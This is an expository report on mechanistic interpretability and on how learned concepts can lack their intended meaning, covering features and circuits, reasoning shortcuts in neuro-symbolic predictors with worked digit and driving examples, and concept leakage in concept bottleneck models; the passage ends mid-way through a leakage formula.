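# Mechanistic interpretability when learned concepts lack their intended meaning

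## What a feature explanation is and where its meaning comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by examining the computation inside them. Engineers design the training procedure, but training produces the network's solution as millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the parts do. Their explanations usually name features, which are internal variables that track something such as a curve in a picture or the positive sentiment of a sentence, and describe how some features give rise to others and eventually to an output. Readers understand such an explanation mostly through the names, but an explanation with badly chosen names can read just as well as a correct one.

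### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation vector, h, and each entry in that list is a neuron. A direction is a vector w that gives each entry a weight, and its readout is the weighted sum w·h. If h is (2, 0, 1) and w is (0.5, −1, 1), the readout is 2. A single neuron is the special case where w has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. When researchers say that a model has a sentiment direction, they mean that for some w the readout rises and falls with the sentiment of the text.

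Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and computes

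MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries in the middle, after σ, are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

In this formula, neuron i has an input vector wᵢ, which is a row of W₁, and an output vector uᵢ, which is a column of W₂. Its activation is aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), and it adds aᵢuᵢ to the residual stream. Different weights therefore determine when the neuron activates and what it does once active. Training may make the two match, but the architecture does not require them to.

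The word "neuron" makes sense in the MLP because σ acts on each entry separately, which distinguishes the individual entries from other directions. The entries of the residual stream aren't special in this way. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically with completely different entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves "neuron" for spaces like the MLP's, which it describes as having a privileged basis. In the residual stream, researchers have to look for directions, and there are infinitely many candidates.

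### Features, circuits and causes

The best worked example of what the field hopes to deliver is still the account of curve detectors in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a family of neurons in an early layer that fire for curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The weights leading into these neurons are readable. At each point along the curve a neuron detects, it receives a strong positive weight from an earlier, cruder curve detector whose orientation matches the tangent at that point, and earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

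A circuit is a set of features together with the connections that carry out one computation. In language models, the nodes of a circuit are often larger parts, such as attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The standard example is the induction head, which lets a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that even this explanation covers only part of the path from input to output, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

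The explanation also has to be causal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and observing what follows. Olah and colleagues' account of the curve circuit does well by this standard. They used their account of the algorithm to set all the circuit's weights by hand, and the result largely mimicked the original neurons.

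*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides interpretability into four approaches. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs. Attributional work measures how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, influenced the output. Concept-based work looks inside the network for representations of high-level concepts, and mechanistic work traces the causal steps. The difference between the last two matters most for questions of meaning. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), concept-based researchers start with a role and look for the component that fills it, while reverse engineers start with a component and look for its role. Someone who starts with the concept of deception may find a direction that merely correlates with deception in the data at hand, and someone who starts with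 a direction may give it a name that doesn't fit.

### A short history

The underlying ideas are much older than the name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread the representation of a concept over many units, and Hinton showed that networks learn such distributed representations by themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the later development of these ideas through Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a small recurrent network's hidden states to the 2014 visualisations of image classifiers, which showed early layers detecting edges and later ones more complex patterns. In 2015 researchers inspecting text models by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks and line length.

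Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits project, a series of articles that began with *Zoom In* in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels and were then the dominant method in computer vision. In 2021 the project's researchers moved on to language models. Computational linguists had already spent years analysing neurons, attention patterns and internal representations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers reinvented methods and repeated old debates, including the one about correlation and causation. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned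 set.

### What counts as a feature

A concept is a property of inputs that recurs across contexts, such as "pedestrian present" or "the colour red". Barez and colleagues add that people need not have a word for it. "Feature" is harder to define, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

Some definitions tie features to human understanding. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property encoded in neurons. This matches how people talk about curve detectors, but it excludes properties that humans can't interpret. In the superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues noted that a model that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure no human yet understands, and it would be odd to deny that the model has a feature for it. Counting every function of the input as a feature is too broad, since "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as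 "cat". Elhage and colleagues loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

Bereska and Gavves define features as the basic units of a network's representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. People may or may not be able to understand these units. The definition assumes that a network has one natural set of smallest parts, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In their view, different decompositions suit different purposes. Biologists similarly study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the true one.

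Other definitions are based on how a feature is used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that "feature" is applied to neurons, directions and circuit nodes, whose common property is that a researcher can intervene on them. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to what the model does about that concept. In work on sparse autoencoders, "feature" often just means one of the autoencoder's learned units. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word this way and treats the relation between these units and human concepts as an open question.

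Whether a feature can have a "wrong" meaning depends on how "feature" is defined. If a feature is by definition a human-understandable property, it can't, because the property is the meaning. If a supposed dog-head neuron turns out to fire for fur, the network has a fur feature there and no dog-head feature. If a feature is a basic unit of representation, its name isn't part of the definition, so any mistake belongs to the person who named it. The question of whether a name fits is clear only if a feature is an internal variable that the network represents and uses. Researchers can measure what the variable tracks and what effects it has, and the name is a claim about both that can be false. The rest of this report uses this definition.

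Much of the confusion comes from using the word "feature" for two things. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean a direction in activation space or the bridge's presence in the input. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content, and Williams and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers do the same. Which vehicles a network has and what they represent are then separate questions.

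### Three meanings under one name

Even when it is clear which unit a name such as "dog head" labels, the name can refer to the intended meaning, to what the unit responds to, or to what its output does.

The intended meaning of a concept is whatever a designer, annotator or reader has in mind. For some models, the designer lists the concepts first, builds the network around them, and expects each score to represent the concept it is labeled with. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) formalizes this expectation, requiring roughly that every learned concept match one true concept, up to harmless changes such as reordering or negation. A model can fit the correct answers as well as possible without meeting this condition. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving model that correctly stops for a pedestrian,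 but whose explanation is that the light is red. An ordinary language model has no such list of true concepts to compare with, and the person who describes its features supplies the intended meaning after training.

A complete account of what a unit responds to includes every input that activates it, even inputs nobody has tested. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors in several ways. They generated images that excite the neurons as strongly as possible, collected the photographs that excite them most, drew synthetic curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour started. They still did not rule out a rare second trigger. Higher-level units are harder to identify, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will both respond to nearly every photograph of a dog.

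The later layers determine what the output does. Olah and colleagues also checked which units receive input from the curve detectors and found that those units involve curves. A dispute about truth in language models shows why this check is necessary. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones, and took the result as evidence of what the model believes. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes often relied on something that correlated with truth in the training data but did not carry over well to other contexts. They also objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built new datasets and pushed activations along the directions their own probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true statements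 as false. Williams and colleagues describe this exchange as a case of philosophy improving an experiment. It also shows that people had used the name "truth" for both a correlation and a cause before anyone tested the two separately.

### From training to a tested explanation

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. Before this work starts, training has already determined which concepts the network has and how it stores them. A feature explanation depends on these two outcomes of training as well as the three steps, and each of the five can go wrong in a different way.

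1. Training: a network can reach correct answers through internal variables that track the wrong property.
2. Representation: the network may spread one concept over many neurons or store several unrelated concepts in the same neuron, so that no single neuron carries the concept cleanly.
3. Extraction: the method for finding units may split a variable that the network uses, merge it with another, or miss it.
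4. Naming: a person or a language model looks at a sample of the inputs that activate a unit and writes a description that is too broad, too narrow or true only of that sample.
5. Testing: a test may look only at what activates the unit and ignore its effects, or let several incompatible explanations pass.

In a model built around listed concepts, the designer names each unit's concept before training and already knows which unit to read, so there is little need for extraction. When a unit doesn't match its name, the remedy depends on whether the designer needed it to track the named concept. If someone has labeled a unit "dog head" but it tracks fur, a better description corrects the explanation without changing the network. But if the designer needed the unit to track dog heads, a better description only identifies the failure, and fixing it requires further training or a change to the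 training.

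## Why training on correct answers leaves concepts undetermined

Training can give a concept the wrong meaning even when designers named the concept in advance, the rule that uses it is correct and the finished model makes no mistakes. The clearest examples come from neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with a rule written by people. The network, called the concept extractor, takes an input x, such as a dashcam image, and estimates a concept vector c, which lists a value for each named concept (red light: yes, pedestrian: no). The rule then infers a label y, such as "stop", from c. Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data usually contain only inputs and labels, and the extractor has to learn the concepts from their effect on the label.

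Write β(c) for the label that the rule assigns to the concept vector c. Predictors such as DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, compute the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and in one image the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, independently. Three concept vectors lead to "stop": red light only (0.72), pedestrian only (0.02) and both (0.18). The model therefore stops with probability 0.92, the sum of the three. If the extractor swapped the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian, the model would still stop with probability 0.92. Training raises the probability of the correct label, but that probability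 is a sum, so it doesn't show how much each concept vector contributed.

### The definition of a reasoning shortcut

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. This excludes ordinary underfitting. Further training can correct a half-trained model with bad concepts because it also gets labels wrong, whereas a shortcut already has the best score available.

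To study shortcuts without the details of images, researchers describe an extractor by a remapping α, which takes the true concept vector of an input to the one that the extractor outputs. A perfect extractor has the identity as its remapping. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, give the condition for a shortcut in its most compact form:

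β(α(c)) = β(c)

Here α is not the identity, and the equation has to hold for every true concept vector c that occurs in the training data. The rule then gives the same label for the wrong concepts as for the right ones. A shortcut is deterministic if the extractor assigns probability 1 to a single concept vector. The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of remappings that satisfy the equation, minus one for the identity. It depends on the task and on which remappings the extractor can learn, but not on the kind of logic used, because all the common architectures return β(c) when the extractor assigns probability 1 to c.

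### Adding two digits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates the problem with a model that adds two handwritten digits. The training set has two examples: a 4 next to a 5, with the label 9, and a 3 next to a 2, with the label 5. A single extractor reads each image separately and assigns it a digit from 0 to 9. If a(4) is the digit it assigns to images of a 4, and so on, the labels impose two equations:

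a(4) + a(5) = 9

a(3) + a(2) = 5

The first equation has ten solutions, because a(4) can be anything from 0 to 9, which then determines a(5). The second has six, because neither digit can exceed 5. Any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other, so 10 × 6 = 60 mappings fit the data, and only one is intended. An extractor could misread every digit, taking 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right.

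A third example, "42 gives 6", connects the two equations. Once the extractor has settled on a reading for 2, every other reading follows, and six mappings remain:

| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | all four digits distinct |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 and 5 merged |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | intended |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 4 merged |
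| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | all four digits distinct |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | all four digits distinct |

Adding the example "22 gives 4" forces a(2) to be 2 and leaves only the intended mapping, so four well-chosen examples are enough to determine it. A million more images of "45" and "32" in different handwriting would have ruled out none of the 60 mappings, because only new combinations of digits can rule mappings out.

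### Stopping for a pedestrian

More varied data solve the problem in the digit task but not in the driving task. Even with only two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", and training data that contain all four combinations of them, many remappings fit. The rule gives "go" when neither is present and "stop" for the other three combinations. A remapping that fits the data must therefore leave "neither" unchanged, but it can send each of the other three combinations to any of those three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that fit perfectly, of which 26 are shortcuts. One of them swaps the two concepts. Another turns on "red light" for either hazard and never turns on "pedestrian".

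When the model that turns on "red light" for either hazard stops for a pedestrian, it gives the false explanation described earlier, that the light is red. If the light is green, a passenger who can see it will notice the error. An engineer reading a log of concepts and decisions can't detect it, because the log is internally consistent. It shows that the model detected a red light, applied the rule and stopped the vehicle.

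Marconato and colleagues then reuse the extractor in an autonomous ambulance, where a new rule allows the vehicle to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Red lights and pedestrians now have different consequences. When a person is on the road, the extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. An extractor that swaps the two concepts would make the same mistake, and would also stop the ambulance at a red light on an empty road because it would report the light as a pedestrian. Testing on the original task could not have revealed either fault, because under the old rule the faulty and correct models take the same action in every situation.

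Formal verification has the same weakness. If an engineer tried to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, and let the trained extractor define "pedestrian" in the specification, the proof would be about whatever the extractor detects.

### When labels do identify the concepts

A concept is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as renaming. If the rule assigns the same label to two concept vectors and the extractor is flexible enough to output either, the best-fitting extractor isn't unique, even with infinite data. Yang and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2024. If any label in the data is compatible with more than one concept vector, some unrestricted extractor has zero loss on the labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts.

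There is also a positive result. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the true concepts. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The listed concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the label, and the model's rule is the true one.
- Each input has one true concept vector, which a good enough extractor could read off. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would violate this.
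- The rule gives each concept vector exactly one label.
- Spreading probability over concept vectors with different labels lowers the model's confidence in its answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but not every form of fuzzy logic does.

Under the last assumption, removing the deterministic shortcuts also removes those that are mixtures. If two concept vectors lead to the same label, a model can give each a probability of one half and still be certain of the label, so a task with even one deterministic shortcut generally has infinitely many mixed ones. The theorem applies to the best possible fit with unlimited data and gives no guarantee for a model that has nearly converged on a finite data set.

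Wang, Tsamoura and Roth showed in 2023 that a guarantee also holds for finite data when the extractor reads each object separately. If the rule gives a different label to each input whose objects all have the same value, such as 00, 11 and 22, then a low label error forces a low concept error. Addition meets this condition because the doubles sum to 0, 2, 4 and so on, which is also why "22 gives 4" settled the digit example. The exclusive-or rule, which outputs whether two bits differ, fails it because 00 and 11 share a label, and an extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right. The guarantee is weak because, with k objects per input, the bound on the concept error shrinks only as the k-th root of the label error. For pairs of digits, the label error has to fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold.

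In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) examine whether a designer could check a rule before training by testing whether the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies the constraints. They mostly consider mappings that give every output a different concept, but even then a task can be ambiguous. If four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the constraints are that the first and last sum to 3 and the middle two sum to 3, eight mappings are valid. One test for ambiguity is to check whether every swap of two concepts breaks a constraint. Every unambiguous task passes this test, but so do some ambiguous ones. For example, suppose three outputs stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Any swap violates a constraint, yet (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and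 (2, 0, 1) are all valid.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is, in general, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. One alternative mapping is enough to show that a task is ambiguous, and it is easy to verify, but showing that none exists can require an exhaustive search. Their program does this search and can establish uniqueness for tasks small enough to enumerate.

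Takemura and colleagues explain many shortcuts by symmetries, which are relabellings of the concept values that turn every valid mapping into another valid one. They apply the same relabelling to every concept, which works for digits but not for a scene in which colour has two possible values and shape has three. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, gives each concept its own relabelling instead. Xu compared the two definitions on CLE4EVR, a benchmark of rendered three-dimensional objects. The original definition, applied by padding all the lists of values to the same length, failed to account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, while separate relabellings accounted for all of them.

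### Four causes

The number of shortcuts depends on the four causes that Marconato and colleagues identify: the rule, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the class of maps the extractor can learn.

How far labels determine concepts depends partly on the rule that connects them. With two binary concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives the four combinations the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label determines both concepts. The rule "c₁ or c₂" gives three combinations the same label. If M combinations share a label, and the data and the extractor impose no further restriction, they multiply the number of fitting remappings by M to the power M, which is where the 27 in the driving example came from. Realistic rules give far more combinations the same label. BDD-OIA, the dashcam data set behind the driving example, has 20 binary concepts and four yes-or-no actions. That makes 1,048,576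 combinations of concepts and at most 16 sets of actions, an average of at least 65,536 combinations for each set. Some combinations can't occur, since a traffic light isn't red and green at once, but the remaining combinations still far outnumber the sets of actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies the task as ambiguous even with every combination in the training set.

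The coverage of the training data affects how many remappings are possible. A remapping only has to give correct labels for the combinations that occur in training, so each new combination adds a condition it must meet. Wider coverage alone reduced the 60 mappings to six and then to one. Benchmark designers also limit coverage to create shortcuts. In one digit task from the suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, the training data contains only pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits, which guarantees shortcuts even for an extractor that reads each image separately.

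The standard training objective scores only the labels. If the model also had to reconstruct the input from its concepts, merging a 3 with a 5 would increase its loss, because the merged concept wouldn't specify which digit to draw. Of the 60 mappings that fit the first two digit examples, 24 merge at least two digits and would be penalized. The other 36 keep the digits apart, and reconstruction doesn't distinguish the intended mapping from the 35 wrong ones.

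**The class of learnable maps.** The digit example assumed that one extractor reads each image separately, so an image of a 4 gets the same reading wherever it appears. An extractor that takes in both images at once is under no such restriction, and can read the 4 in "42" differently from the 4 in "45". For this extractor the third example adds seven new options (the pairs of digits that sum to 6) and the fourth adds five:

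| Training examples | Fitting maps, each image read separately | Fitting maps, both images read together |
|---|---|---|
| 45 gives 9, 32 gives 5 | 60 | 60 |
| and 42 gives 6 | 6 | 420 |
| and 22 gives 4 | 1 | 2,100 |

The same data determine what the concepts mean for one architecture but not for the other. Reading objects separately is easy when the input is two digits side by side, but in a street scene some component first has to find the objects, and its mistakes become part of the training signal.

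### What trained models do

The counts show how many wrong solutions are available, but not how often training ends up in one. A network might in principle be more likely to learn the intended concepts because they are easier, but in some tasks the wrong ones are probably easier. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* discusses a model that has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still always answer correctly, and telling two classes apart is simpler than telling ten apart.

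For shortcuts like these, the gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy follows by arithmetic. The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume that the training combinations and concept values occur equally often:

| Rule | Shortcut | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits, trained on "45" and "32" | 2, 3, 4, 5 read as 4, 1, 3, 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Whether two bits differ | 0 and 1 swapped | 100% | 0% |
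| Whether the sum of two digits is odd | each digit read as 0 or 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Stop for a pedestrian or a red light | the two concepts swapped | 100% | 50% |

The swapped driving concepts score 50% because the swap changes nothing when both hazards are present or both are absent.

Xu measured where such errors occur in trained models, using arithmetic on handwritten digits with ten training runs per task. Out of 40,000 evaluations, 94 combined a correct answer with wrong digits, and in all 94 the answer was a product of zero. Once a model has read one digit as 0, it can read the other as anything and still get the right answer. Xu had used the theory to certify 48 other answer values as safe, meaning that symmetries account for every alternative there, and none of the 94 errors fell on those values. When Xu rewrote the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the errors moved to 7.

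This is good evidence that the structure of the rule determines where concepts are vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about how often whole concepts go wrong, because the 94 cases are fewer than one evaluation in 400 and look like occasional misreadings by models that had mostly learned their digits. Xu calculated that if each model misread the two digits independently at its usual rates, there would be 6.2 such errors per run. The models made 9.4, so chance doesn't fully explain them. Training seems to add some errors where the rule doesn't penalise them.

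Evidence for wholesale shortcuts comes from tasks designed to permit them. Marconato and colleagues tested several architectures on four data sets and found that shortcuts arise even with large, unbiased training data. Bortolotti and colleagues compared neuro-symbolic and purely neural models and concluded that getting high-quality concepts is far from solved for both. It is harder to say how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, because detecting them directly takes concept annotations, and people usually train on labels alone because they don't have these annotations. Training several models and comparing their concepts is a partial substitute. If the concepts differ even though every model gives correct labels, the labels can't have determined the concepts, although agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right.

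### When renaming helps

If the extractor has learned good concepts under the wrong names, the obvious remedy is to rename them. Someone annotates a few inputs, compares the annotations with the extractor's outputs, and relabels each output with the concept it corresponds to. In the first row of the table of six mappings, for example, the extractor reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 5, 6 and 3. Without relabeling, the rule would add two 5s as 3 + 3 and get 6. But each digit has its own reading, so a dictionary (0 means 2, 5 means 3, 6 means 4, 3 means 5) recovers the correct digits, and the rule then gives 10.

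Such a dictionary exists whenever the learned concepts meet the earlier condition of matching the true ones up to reordering and an invertible relabelling of each concept's values. According to *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, a standard matching algorithm can then recover the correspondence exactly from annotated examples. Some tasks produce only shortcuts of this kind. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent can confuse the names of the two objects without affecting its reward, but it still tells the objects apart, so relabelling them would fix the confusion.

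Renaming fails when the extractor has merged concepts. In the second row of the table, 3 and 5 both come out as 4. Renaming that output "3 or 5" makes the explanation true but doesn't identify which digit was in the image. The driving model that turns on "red light" for either hazard has the same defect. Calling the concept "reason to stop" makes the log accurate, but the ambulance still can't use it, because the concept layer doesn't preserve whether a person is on the road.

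In an intermediate case, the extractor keeps all the situations distinct but no longer has a separate output for each concept. Suppose the "red light" output is correct and the "pedestrian" output turns on when exactly one of the two hazards is present. An engineer can still work out from both outputs whether there is a pedestrian, but renaming the second output would not make it a pedestrian detector. Of the 27 remappings that fit the driving rule, two are correct up to renaming (the identity and the swap), four scramble the concepts in this way, and 21 merge situations. A lookup table can undo the scrambling of two concepts, but for 20 concepts it could need over a million rows.

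Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite measures merging with a score called collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the extractor never outputs. The model that reads every digit as 0 or 1 uses four of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so its collapse is 0.96. A swap gives a collapse of zero even though the names are wrong, so the score can help judge whether renaming could work but not whether the current names are right. The symmetry approach of Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf has a related limit. It treats the possible meanings as relabellings that can be undone, which leaves out mergers.

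### Networks without a concept layer

These theorems assume a list of concepts and a known rule that connects them to the answer. Models that also learn the rule can get the concepts, the rule, or both wrong, and many more shortcuts are possible. An ordinary image classifier or language model has neither the list nor the rule, and Bortolotti and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for purely neural networks. Takemura and colleagues likewise exclude systems that learn their representations end to end without explicit constraints. The counts and the uniqueness theorems are therefore not results about language models.

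The underlying argument carries over in a weaker form. If several internal variables would support the same outputs on the training data, those outputs can't determine which one the network has learned. Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of a filter in an image network that responds to both red traffic lights and pedestrians. If training never rewards the network for separating the two, a researcher who looks inside for a pedestrian detector may find only this filter. Experiments can establish what the filter responds to, but the training task doesn't determine whether the network will learn the concept the researcher hoped for.

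Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data, might be less prone to this problem because they learn from so many tasks at once. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* considers it plausible that matching huge numbers of images to captions forces a model to separate elementary concepts such as colour and shape, much as "42 gives 6" and "22 gives 4" narrowed down the digits. But models that combine vision and language still fail to identify some basic visual concepts, so using them to annotate concepts can introduce new errors. Stein and colleagues found in 2025 that language models, when prompted to write down concepts and a program that uses them to solve a task, sometimes invent poorly grounded symbols that still give accurate answers. The overview calls this an analogue of reasoning shortcuts with a different origin, since no fixed rule creates the ambiguity.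 It leaves open whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, a question that it says will require an extension of the theory.

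## Concept bottleneck models and concepts that carry extra information

The most direct way to give a concept its intended meaning is to train the network on labelled examples of it. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first estimates a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form and tested it on two tasks. In one, the model grades arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. In the other, it sorts bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

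A designer can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a penalty for concept errors. The network up to and including that layer is the concept extractor g, the rest is the label predictor f, and the output for an input x is f(g(x)). The label predictor is usually a single linear layer. In a bird classifier, it scores each species by multiplying every concept score by a weight and adding up the results, so a reader can check how much "black wing" counted towards "crow".

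There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns the concepts from annotated images, and f learns the labels from the true concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns as before, and then f learns the labels from g's estimates.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ puts the label first.

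On the birds, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with about 24% for the other two and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. On the x-rays, all three did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better.

Concept bottleneck models are meant to let people correct the model's concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimates with the true values, and correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but those gains are optimistic because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes. However, when they trained an x-ray model jointly with a very small λ, correcting its concepts made its grades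 slightly worse.

### How a correct concept can leak

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the answer beyond what the concept's name covers. Suppose two equally common species both have dark wings, and no concept on the list tells them apart. The score for "wing is dark" is 0.6 for every bird of species A and 0.9 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to yes, so the concept is 100% accurate. But the final layer can compute 20 × (score − 0.75), which gives −3 for A and +3 for B. The usual conversion to probabilities turns these into a 5% and a 95% chance of species B, so the model classifies every bird correctly.

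If someone rounds the scores to 1, the formula gives +5 for every bird, so the model always answers "species B" and its accuracy drops to 50%. Retraining the final layer wouldn't help, since the rounded scores are identical. A user's correction causes the same error. If an ornithologist confirms that a bird of species A has a dark wing and sets the score to 1, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

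Joint training favors this arrangement because it lowers the total loss. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 in place of 1 add about 0.31 to the average concept error, measured by the standard logarithmic loss. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error by λ = 0.01 for the birds, so the total loss would rise by only 0.003. Separating the two species lowers the label error by about 0.64, roughly 200 times as much. Leaking would still reduce the total loss with λ = 1.

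### The experiments that established leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade knee x-rays using a single clinical concept each. One concept isn't enough to grade a knee, and a predictor given its true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. The single concept's score must therefore have carried much more information than its name implies. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true value, which suggested that separate training would solve the problem.

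Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained a network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. If the scores had carried only the concepts' true values, it would have been right about 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The first network had never received any information about odd and even, but its scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary of "4" or "5", and that distance gives some information about which digit the image contains.

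Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether a separate unit for the missing information would solve the problem. They built a task with three unrelated concepts, labelled only two, and added an unlabelled unit for the third. The extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

### Measuring leakage

In these experiments the researchers knew how much the true concepts could predict. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the same comparison into a score. For a concept with true value c and estimated score ĉ, the concepts-task leakage is

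CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

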